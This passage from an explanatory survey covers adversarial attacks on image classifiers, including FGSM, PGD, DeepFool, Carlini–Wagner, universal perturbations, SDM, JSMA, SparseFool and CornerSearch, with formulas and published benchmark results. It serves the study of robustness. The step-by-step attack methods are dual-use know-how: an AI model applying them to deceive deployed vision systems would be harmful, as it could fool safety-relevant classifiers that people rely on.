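The attack only raised the loss for "hog", without targeting another class, and "wombat" happened to end up with the highest probability. The new top class need not be the original runner-up. *An Introduction to Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, a tutorial from the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, attacks a hog photograph using a different version of ResNet-50. For the unaltered picture, that network's second-highest class was "wild boar", at 0.03%, and "wombat" was not in the top three. After the attack, the top class was again "wombat", at 99.998%. A likely reason is that wild boars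 resemble pigs, so a change that lowers the "hog" logit tends to lower the "wild boar" logit as well.

### Why the most influential values move first

The pig attack, which has an L∞ budget, adds a multiple of the gradient itself, so a value with ten times the influence moves ten times as far, until clipping stops it. The best single step under L∞ would instead move every value by the same amount.

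The six-pixel classifier shows what follows from this. Suppose each step changes the pixels by 0.01 times their weights, in the direction that lowers the margin, with a limit of 0.2 per pixel. The table gives the size of each pixel's change so far:

| Steps | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixels 3 and 4 | Pixels 5 and 6 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | −0.225 |
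| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

After four steps, the perturbation is exactly the L2 solution, −0.04w, and the picture is on the boundary. Pixel 1 reaches its limit at the fifth step. After that, only the less influential pixels can change, and after 40 steps the perturbation is the L∞ solution. The last 20 steps lower the margin by only 0.1. An attacker who stops early therefore gets a perturbation concentrated in the most influential pixels, even though the budget allows the same change in every pixel.

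The pig attack works the same way, except that each value's influence changes as the picture does. Each step moves a value by 0.1 times its gradient. If the gradient stayed at 0.08, the value would reach the limit of 2/255 in one step, and at 0.008 it would take about ten. At 0.0001, the value would move by 0.0003 in 30 steps, which is less than a tenth of an 8-bit level, so rounding would remove the change. A value can also reverse direction if its gradient changes sign.

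The length of a raw gradient step depends on the size of the gradient, which has little to do with how much the picture needs to change. Zhang ran into this problem with a small network trained on handwritten digits. The gradients were so small that Zhang multiplied them by 10,000 and took 1,000 steps, yet the result was not much better than a single step based on the signs of the gradient. The attack seemed to have no effect on one of the 0s. To remedy this, Zhang used only the signs at every step.

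### Aiming at "airliner"

To get a particular wrong answer, the tutorial changes what the attack maximises. The new objective is the loss for the correct class minus the loss for the target:

maximise over δ: loss(x + δ, hog) − loss(x + δ, airliner)

This looks as if it involves all 1,000 classes, since each loss does. Writing out the cross-entropy shows otherwise. The loss for any class c is

loss_c = log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) − z_c

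where the sum runs over every class. The first term is the same whichever class c is, so it disappears when one loss is subtracted from the other:

loss_hog − loss_airliner = z_airliner − z_hog

The attack raises the "airliner" logit and lowers the "hog" logit. It is the same as the six-pixel attack, with "hog" in place of "peak", except that the attacker must recalculate the gradient at every step.

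Because the factor 1 − p cancels, the steps don't shrink when the classifier is confident. An attack with this objective would therefore not be as slow over the first 15 steps as the untargeted one was.

A drawback of this objective is that it omits the other 998 classes. If the logits are 2 for "hog", 10 for "airliner" and 12 for "wombat", the objective is 8, which would indicate a large success, but the classifier outputs "wombat".

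This could have been a problem for the pig, because the targeted attack in Zhang's code starts from the perturbation that had already produced "wombat". By then "hog" had almost no probability left, and lowering its logit further did nothing to displace "wombat". The attack had to raise the "airliner" logit above the "wombat" logit without acting on "wombat" directly. It did so within 100 more steps, with every pixel value still within 2/255 of the original. Zhang describes the network as confident that the pig was an airliner, but gives no probability.

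An alternative is to minimise the "airliner" loss alone. Its downhill direction is

∇z_airliner − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

so it pushes each class down in proportion to that class's current probability. On the original photograph, where "hog" has 99.6%, this is almost the same direction as the tutorial's. On the altered photograph, where "wombat" has 99.99%, it would push down "wombat" instead. The price is that the steps become short again as "airliner" approaches 100%.

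A targeted attack can also succeed with low confidence. Weights & Biases used the same difference of losses to turn the hog into a Lakeland terrier. "Lakeland terrier" ranked first with a probability of only 7.3%, ahead of "wombat" at 3.8% and "West Highland white terrier" at 3.4%. Its logit was about 0.7 higher than that of "wombat". In the untargeted attack on the same network, the logit for "wombat" was 11.5 higher than that of the runner-up, "bucket". The published code doesn't limit the perturbation, because it adds a clipped copy to the original perturbation instead of replacing it, so a tight budget can't explain the difference. The search method is a more likely cause, since this attack used Adam, which adjusts the step length for each value separately.

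The same method applies to other photographs. The tutorial's code identifies "hog" and "airliner" by their numbers in ImageNet's list of classes, 341 and 404. Attacking a photograph of a mountain would mean loading that picture and replacing 341 with the number for "alp", ImageNet's class for mountain peaks. The margin and the gradients for that photograph determine whether 2/255 would be enough.

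### The other pig picture

The tutorial's slides open with a pig-to-airliner example that is separate from the ResNet-50 attack. Mądry and Kolter show a photograph labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add 0.005 times a noise pattern, which they mark "NOT random", the label becomes "airliner" with 99% confidence.

The changes in that picture are at most 0.005, or about 1.3 levels out of 255, compared with 2 levels in the ResNet-50 attack. The attack also had a smaller lead to overcome. The classifier gave the correct class 91% on the original picture, which puts it 2.3 logits ahead of all the others combined, less than half the 5.5 that "hog" had on ResNet-50. The slides don't include the classifier's name or the number of steps, and the 99% for "airliner" applies only to this picture.

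## Methods that change every pixel slightly

The attacks on the pig image belong to a family of white-box methods that spread the perturbation over almost every input value. These methods differ in what they optimise, how they take each step and when they stop, and most were developed to fix a fault in an earlier one.

### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the perturbation with the smallest L2 size that makes a classifier answer a chosen wrong class, t. They replaced that condition with a loss term, which has a usable gradient:

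minimise c‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how heavily the distance from the original picture counts. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the picture unchanged, and if it is close to zero, the result can differ greatly from the original. The attacker solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the closest picture that the classifier labels t. Because c multiplies the distance, the largest c that works gives the closest picture, although Szegedy and colleagues write that they looked for the smallest.

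The method runs L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, for each value of c. L-BFGS uses the last few gradients to estimate how the loss surface curves, and the version used here keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. It would find the exact answer if the loss were bowl-shaped, but a network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation.

The attack worked on every picture tested, against several handwritten-digit networks, AlexNet and a car detector built from a network trained on YouTube images. It had no fixed limit on how much it could change a picture. For 64 photographs attacked on AlexNet, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 levels out of 255.

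The drawback was time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, measured more than 50 seconds for a single CIFAR-10 picture on a laptop.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did away with the search. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget:

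x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method treats the classifier's loss as linear and takes the single best step under an L∞ limit, which caps how much any pixel can change. It doesn't check whether that step changed the classifier's answer. It took 0.18 seconds on a laptop where L-BFGS took 50.

The best-known picture in the field comes from this paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the sign pattern alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. In GoogLeNet's rescaled units, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit file can store.

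Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how often the attack succeeds beyond the panda example. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, a classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 99.9% with ε = 0.25. A deeper network had an error rate of 89.4% at the same setting, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 87.15% with ε = 0.1, again in rescaled units. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range of pixel values and easy to see, but the researchers argue that it is acceptable because each pixel in these digits is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read them.

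### Why smaller steps work better

For a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation that the L∞ budget allows. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and a single long step can go wrong. Take an invented classifier whose margin depends on the changes a and b to two input values:

m = 0.2 − 2a + b(1 − 30a)

Each value can change by at most 0.1. At the starting point, the margin's derivative is −2 with respect to *a* and +1 with respect to *b*, so FGSM raises *a* by 0.1 and lowers *b* by 0.1. The new margin is 0.2, the same as before. Lowering *b* reduces the margin only while *a* is below 1/30, and the full step takes *a* well past that.

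A shorter step in the same direction would do a little better, but no step length would cross the boundary. The lowest margin in that direction is 0.125, reached when both values have moved by 0.05, and the full step goes past that point. Something similar may explain why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM couldn't fool a network on every picture, however large they made ε.

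Now suppose the attacker moves each value by 0.02 at a time and recalculates the signs after every step:

| Steps | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

After two steps the sign for b flips, and b starts moving the other way. The attack crosses the boundary at the fifth step and ends with b at the opposite limit from where FGSM put it.

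This is the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇loss(xₖ, y)))

Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. They set the step size α to one level out of 255 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps. When ε is 8 levels, that makes 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

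"Adversarial examples in the physical world" tested FGSM and an iterative version of it on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The limit on how much each pixel could change, ε, ranged from 2 to 128 levels. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest limits, then barely improved until ε reached 32. It brought accuracy close to zero only when ε was near 128, where the noise also hides the object from people. The iterative method did better than FGSM at every limit below 48, after which it stopped improving.

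Many of the mistakes were uninteresting, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class the network considered least likely, changing the pixels in the direction that lowered the loss for that class. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a misclassification rate above 99% for this version.

Small steps matter most when the attacker wants the classifier to choose a particular class. Carlini and Wagner tested FGSM and the iterative method on Inception v3 with random target classes, letting each use whatever ε it needed. FGSM reached the target on 2% of pictures and the iterative method on 99%.

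### Projected gradient descent and random starts

An attack that always starts from the original picture can follow only one path, which may end at a poor local peak of the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead start from a random point inside the budget, then take the same steps as in the basic iterative method. After each step, the program projects the picture, which means moving it to the nearest permitted point. Under L∞ this is the clipping already described, and under L2 it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The whole procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although the attacker is increasing the loss. The attacker can repeat it from new starting points and succeeds if any run fools the classifier.

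Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures until the loss levelled off. The end points lay far apart, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, yet their losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss.

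"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested FGSM and PGD on networks trained on adversarial examples to make them resistant. On an ordinary MNIST network, FGSM alone cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so a stronger attack could lower it only a little further. With a budget of 0.3, the resistant MNIST network was 95.6% accurate under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 starts. The resistant CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 levels, was 87.3% accurate on unaltered pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

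Later results suggest that similar losses from different starting points are less reassuring than they seem. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a resistant CIFAR-10 model had 57.4% accuracy under a standard attack. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a sample of 1,000 pictures, so chance may account for some of the drop, though probably not all. If a picture lies near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss from one start can change the predicted label. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that restarts help most against models trained for robustness.

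Another weakness of standard PGD is its fixed step size. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) used a random step size instead and got better results than standard PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without extra computation.

### DeepFool

PGD needs a budget set in advance, and its result gives little indication of how much of that budget was necessary. DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary.

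If the classifier is a weighted sum with margin m and weights w, the smallest L2 perturbation that removes the margin is

δ = −(m / ‖w‖₂²) · w

For the six-pixel picture of the peak, m is 0.9 and ‖w‖₂² is 22.5, which gives the −0.04w found earlier. DeepFool treats a network as linear near the current picture and takes this step with the gradient of the margin in place of w. It then recalculates the margin and its gradient, and repeats the process until the label changes. The steps tend to settle on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the picture across.

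With many classes, each rival k has its own margin mₖ, and the estimated distance to its boundary is

|mₖ| / ‖∇mₖ‖₂

DeepFool steps toward the rival class with the smallest distance, which need not be the runner-up. A class that trails by 2 logits, with a gradient of length 10, is 0.2 away, while one that trails by 3, with a gradient of length 30, is only 0.1 away. DeepFool has to compute a gradient for each class it checks, so CleverHans, a public library of attack programs, lets the user limit the number of classes. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) also notes that DeepFool can't target a class of the attacker's choice.

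In the original tests, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. On one CIFAR-10 network, they were slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS (2.3% compared with 2.4%) and took about 1 second to compute, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds.

The comparison with FGSM exaggerates DeepFool's advantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted DeepFool's perturbation to each picture, but gave FGSM a single ε for each dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of pictures. They also compared the perturbations by L2 size, although FGSM is designed to limit L∞ size. When they adapted DeepFool to L∞, FGSM's perturbations on four smaller networks were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

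### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

DeepFool takes the best step it can see at each point, and the steps may not add up to the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner went back to the approach of L-BFGS, a distance term plus a term for the wrong answer, and rebuilt it. Their attack solves

minimise over w: ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Here w is a list of new variables, one per input value, and c now multiplies the term for the wrong answer.

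The tanh formula keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the attack needs no clipping. Carlini and Wagner could therefore use Adam, an optimiser that carries momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping would disrupt that momentum. The formula also makes nearly white and nearly black pixels change slowly, because a value x changes at 2x(1 − x) times the rate of its w. This factor is 0.5 for mid-grey and 0.02 at x = 0.99.

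The term for the wrong answer is

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

The function f is the logit of the target's strongest competitor minus the target's own logit. Unlike the pig tutorial's objective, f covers every class, and it can't fall below zero until the target beats all the others. Once the target leads by κ, f stops changing, and the attack only shrinks the distance. When κ is zero, the target needs only a minimal lead, while a larger κ makes the classifier more confident in its mistake.

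#### Why use logits and not probabilities?

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the loss function f on 1,000 MNIST cases. With random targets, the version that measures the margin in logits succeeded every time, while the one that measures it in probabilities succeeded 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% longer than the logit version's.

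The shape of the softmax explains this. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an original picture to an adversarial example. Its probability therefore follows an S-curve that is nearly flat at the start. When the target's logit is 14 below the top class's, raising it by 1 adds only about a millionth to its probability, so c has to be around a million for the attack to make progress. Near the boundary the curve is steep, and the same c is so large that distance no longer affects the attack. The logit margin changes at a similar rate along the whole line, so one value of c works throughout.

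Untargeted cross-entropy is also flat at the start, so the attack on the pig began slowly. A defence called defensive distillation flattens the slope so much that the computer usually rounds the gradient to zero. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it made the logits about 80 times larger, and L-BFGS and DeepFool, which use the softmax output, had no gradient to follow. The logit-based attack still succeeded on every picture.

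#### Choosing the constant

If c is too small, the loss is lowest near the original image, so the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations as c grew. Carlini and Wagner choose c by binary search, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. Their 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps require 200,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for FGSM. They can also repeat the search from random points near the original to avoid poor local solutions.

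The original tests did not limit the size of the perturbation, so the relevant result is how large it was. The attack reached a randomly chosen target class on every picture, with an average L2 perturbation of 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on Inception v3. The Inception figure is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of less than half an 8-bit level across the network's 268,203 input values. For untargeted attacks on the same network, the average perturbation was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks, but took no more than a few minutes per picture.

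### One perturbation for many pictures

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that changes a network's answer on most pictures.

The program starts with v at zero and goes through a set of training pictures. If adding v to a picture already changes its label, the program moves on. If not, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would change the label, adds that to v, and projects v back inside the budget. It repeats these passes through the set until the share of pictures with changed labels exceeds a chosen target.

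They built each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet pictures, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. With an L∞ budget of 10 levels out of 255, it changed the label on these shares of the test pictures:

| Network | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% |

These figures count every change of label, including those on images the network had already misclassified. The effect is still much larger than that of random noise. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and the L2 norm limited to 2,000, a universal perturbation changed about 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while a random perturbation of the same norm changed 10%.

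Even when the program used only 500 pictures, fewer than one per ImageNet class, its perturbation for GoogLeNet changed the labels of more than 30% of new pictures. The attacker can't choose the wrong labels, which tend to fall into a few dominant classes.

A perturbation that works on many pictures must be much larger than one tailored to a single picture. The L2 budget of 2,000 is about 4% of an average picture's L2 norm, roughly 20 times the 0.19% that DeepFool needed on GoogLeNet when it tailored the perturbation to each picture. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* notes that people can often just make out a 4% distortion, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "quasi-imperceptible". But once the attacker has v, they can attack a new picture by adding v to it, without access to the network.

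### SDM

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how PGD, when it maximises cross-entropy, can move toward a failed attack even though a successful one is within the budget. They compare two altered versions of one picture, for a classifier with ten classes. In the first, the classifier gives the correct class 30.3% and the strongest wrong class 20.2%, so the attack fails. In the second, it gives the correct class 34.7% but a wrong class 57.5%, so the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy is nevertheless higher for the failure (1.196) than for the success (1.057).

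Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness to find out how often this happens. PGD failed on 190 pictures where a Carlini–Wagner attack limited to the same budget succeeded, yet PGD's failures had a higher average loss than the Carlini–Wagner successes. Across their tests, the problem affected 1.5% to 3% of pictures, a small share but about the size of the differences between modern attacks.

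SDM stands for sequential difference maximization. Its objective is

maximise P_τ − P_y

where P_y is the probability of the correct class and P_τ that of the strongest wrong class. Liu and colleagues argue that climbing this difference directly tends to get stuck, so they split the work into stages. Each stage takes several PGD-style steps, using the sign of the gradient and then projecting, and passes its result on to the next:

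1. The first stage simply lowers P_y.
2. Stage n, from the second onward, raises P_τ − P_y while pushing down the class that currently ranks n-th in probability, so that its share can go to the strongest wrong class.

For the later stages they use a ratio as the loss. With Pₙ for the n-th highest probability, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

(P_τ − P_y) / (P_τ − Pₙ) while the attack is failing

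(P_τ − P_y) / (M − (P_τ − Pₙ)) once it has succeeded

where M is the largest value of the gap P_τ − Pₙ. While the attack fails, the numerator is negative, so a larger denominator brings the ratio closer to zero. After success the numerator is positive, so a smaller denominator raises the ratio. Either way, increasing the loss widens the gap between the strongest wrong class and the n-th. The switch between the two forms is there to keep that push in the same direction.

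A cycle is one full pass through the stages. For a total of 100 steps, Liu and colleagues use two cycles of five stages, with ten steps per stage. The attack stops when the steps run out.

Using probabilities seems to be less of a problem for SDM than Carlini and Wagner's results would suggest. SDM uses only the signs of the gradient, so very small gradients harm it less, and the networks in these tests are seldom as confident as ordinary ones.

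The main comparison used ResNet-34 networks, each trained with one of four defences, and an L∞ budget of 8/255. PGD, Carlini–Wagner and SDM each had 500 steps. APGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had ten runs of 50. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four defences:

| Pictures | PGD | APGD | Carlini–Wagner | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
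| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 74.7% | 75.7% | 77.7% | 80.2% |

Liu and colleagues stress that SDM leads PGD by 5.0 to 5.5 points and APGD by 4.2 to 4.5. Its lead over Carlini–Wagner is smaller, at 1.5 to 2.6 points. Since Carlini–Wagner also compares the correct class with its rivals, much of SDM's advantage over PGD probably comes from dropping cross-entropy, and less from the stages.

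On six larger ImageNet models, with 100 steps, SDM led PGD by an average of 1.7 points and APGD by 1.2. On one of them, Swin-L, SDM succeeded on 70.3% of pictures in about 3 hours of computing. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, succeeded on 70.5% but took 112 hours. Each SDM step takes about 10% longer than a PGD step on CIFAR-10 and about 2.5% longer on ImageNet.

The gain also depends on the budget. In Liu and colleagues' results, APGD did slightly better than SDM at the larger budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, for example, APGD succeeded on 92.9% of pictures and SDM on 92.6%. They nevertheless write that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tried. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial on some of the same networks and datasets used in the main comparison, and they warn that a new model may need different settings.

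## Methods that change only a few pixels

An attacker with an L0 budget of k can change at most k pixels but can give each of them any colour. Choosing the pixels is a combinatorial problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. For a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 50.

For a classifier that computes a weighted sum of pixels, the best k pixels to change are the k with the largest individual effects. Choosing pixels this way can fail on a neural network, because each pixel's effect depends on which others have changed. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) note in *SparseFool* that finding the smallest set of pixels that causes a misidentification is NP-hard, so no known fast method always finds it. Practical attacks instead look for a small set that works, even if it isn't the smallest.

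### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, adds two pixels at a time to the set. It aims at a chosen class t and gives every pair of pixels p and q two scores:

α = ∂z_t/∂x_p + ∂z_t/∂x_q

β = Σⱼ≠ₜ (∂zⱼ/∂x_p + ∂zⱼ/∂x_q)

α is the rate at which the target's logit rises when both pixels get brighter, and β is the same rate for all the other logits added together. A pair qualifies only if α is positive and β is negative, and the best pair is the one with the largest −αβ. Multiplying the two rewards pairs that do both jobs. A pair with α = 4 and β = −4 scores 16, while one with α = 7 and β = −1 scores only 7, although α − β is 8 for both.

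The attack repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the Jacobian for the current picture.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and take the best.
3. Set both pixels to 1, the maximum, and remove them from the search.
4. Run the network on the new picture. Stop if it answers with the target class, if the attack has used up its allowance of pixels, or if no pixels are left.

It never takes back a change. Papernot and colleagues move each pixel all the way to 1 because smaller moves required more pixels.

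JSMA was tested on LeNet, an early network for handwritten digits, using 30,000 digits and all nine wrong classes for each. When allowed to change up to 14.5% of the pixels, the attack reached its target 97.10% of the time. Successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. A version that darkens pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The hardest digits to produce were 1 and 7, possibly because they have few strokes and the main version can only add white.

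Carlini and Wagner point out a flaw in β, which counts every class equally. If a change would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects it, even though the least likely class would not overtake the target.

The search over pairs also makes JSMA impractical for large pictures. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, so each step would need about 70 billion operations. Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA's success rate fell sharply without the pair search, and they counted JSMA as failing on every ImageNet picture.

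### Starting with every pixel

Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with permission to change every pixel and withdraws that permission from one pixel after another:

1. Run their L2 attack on the pixels that may still change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the attack's objective at the altered picture. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the success.
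3. Restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and leave it there for good.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last picture that worked.

In each round, the L2 attack sets new values for all the remaining pixels. Starting from the previous round's solution avoids most of the computation. Step 2 needs both factors because a pixel can change a lot with little effect on the classifier's output. When Carlini and Wagner dropped the pixel with the smallest change instead, the attack had to change 1.5 times as many pixels.

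With random targets, the attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST, while JSMA needed 56 on the same network. It also reached every target on Inception v3, where a random target took an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels. The easiest of 100 wrong classes took 48 and the hardest about 5,200. The attack could not remove another pixel from the final set, but a different set might be smaller because the attack never reconsiders a pixel it has dropped.

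### Searching without gradients

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) measure the influence of pixels by testing changes to them. Their attack needs only the classifier's top predictions and the probability it assigns to the correct class.

In the first round, the program tests a random 10% of the pixels. It makes a large change to one pixel at a time and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. It then takes the five pixels that caused the largest falls and multiplies their values by 1.5. A value that would leave the valid range wraps around to the other end. In the next round, the program tests the pixels in small squares around those five. The search runs for up to 150 rounds, and the program skips a pixel for 30 rounds after changing it.

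On four versions of the VGG network trained on ImageNet, successful attacks changed an average of 0.40% to 0.55% of the pixels, or roughly 200 to 280 out of 50,176. The attack raised the error rate from 58% to 94% on one of the smaller versions, but only from 46% to 72% on the 19-layer version, which misclassified about half of the images it had previously classified correctly.

The pixels the attack changes overlap only partly with those that have the highest gradient saliency. About 23% of the changed pixels were in the top 10% of a gradient saliency map, compared with 10% expected by chance. The local search never tests most of the image, which may explain some of the mismatch.

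The one-pixel attack, by Su, Vargas and Sakurai, searches for pixel positions and colours together. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them into new candidates and discards the less effective ones. To compare it with other attacks, Modas and colleagues started with one pixel and added more until the attack succeeded. The median was 0.15% of the pixels on one CIFAR-10 network and 0.2% on another, which is one or two pixels, and 9.43% on MNIST, or about 74 pixels. The search took 100 to 310 seconds per picture, so they ran it on only 100 pictures per network and not at all on ImageNet.

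### SparseFool

Modas and colleagues minimise the L1 size of the perturbation instead of the number of changed pixels, which is much easier and also favours a few large changes. They first tried a version of DeepFool that takes L1 steps. On an ImageNet network, it changed the label of almost every picture by altering only 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were outside the valid range. When they clipped these values to between 0 and 255, the success rate fell to 13%.

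SparseFool handles the limits during the search:

1. Run ordinary DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. Calculate the gradient of the margin there and treat the boundary as flat.
3. Take the input value with the most influence and move it just far enough to reach the flat boundary, or as far as the valid range allows.
4. If the picture has not reached the boundary, do the same with the next most influential value.
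5. If the classifier's answer is still the same, start again from the new picture.

Step 5 is necessary because the real boundary is curved. The attacker can also aim slightly beyond the boundary, which takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool changed the label of every picture in 5 to 10 seconds, altering a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues instead set a similar number of randomly chosen values to 0 or 255, the label changed in only 10% to 18% of cases. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool was hundreds of times faster than the one-pixel attack on both networks, but it altered about 11 to 13 pixels rather than one or two.

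### CornerSearch

JSMA cannot undo a poor early choice of pixels. CornerSearch, introduced by Croce and Hein (2019) in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, avoids this by testing all the pixels once and then trying many random combinations. It needs the classifier's logits but no gradients.

It first sets each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are all either 0 or 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this means 8,192 runs of the network. It then ranks the results by how far they raise a rival's logit relative to the original class's, with a separate ranking for each rival. To change several pixels, it draws from the top N entries, choosing rank i with probability

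P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the first entry is 199 times as likely to be chosen as the last. The attack tries 1,000 combinations of two pixels for each ranking, then 1,000 combinations of three, and so on until the label changes or the attack reaches a limit.

Croce and Hein compared six attacks on networks of the same design. The Pointwise Attack starts from a picture that the network already misclassifies and restores as many pixels as it can. The figures for local search come from its original paper.

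| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: mean pixels | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: mean pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 83.9 | 100% | 54.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 87.9% | 46.0 | 100% | 16.6 |
| Local search | 91.4% | 17.6 | 97.3% | 38.4 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 19.4 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Pointwise Attack | 92.4% | 8.8 | 100% | 4.6 |
| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 9.2 | 99.6% | 2.8 |

The three attacks that use gradients did worse on CIFAR-10 than CornerSearch and the Pointwise Attack, which use only the classifier's outputs. The Carlini–Wagner row needs some caution because its figure of 46 pixels on MNIST is almost three times the 16 that Carlini and Wagner reported. The network or the implementation therefore makes a large difference.

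CornerSearch is slow on large pictures because its first stage alone takes about 400,000 runs of the classifier for a 224 × 224 photograph. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine classes, it needed to change a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but it took about 55 times as long and failed on 7% of the pictures.

Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to this setting. Their PGD₀ takes an ordinary gradient step on all the pixels, keeps the changes to the k pixels that contribute most to the size of the step, and restores the other pixels to their original values. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, with a limit of 100 changed pixels, PGD₀ succeeded on 39.3% of pictures, SparseFool on 49.4% and CornerSearch on 64.0%.

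### Attacks with a fixed number of pixels

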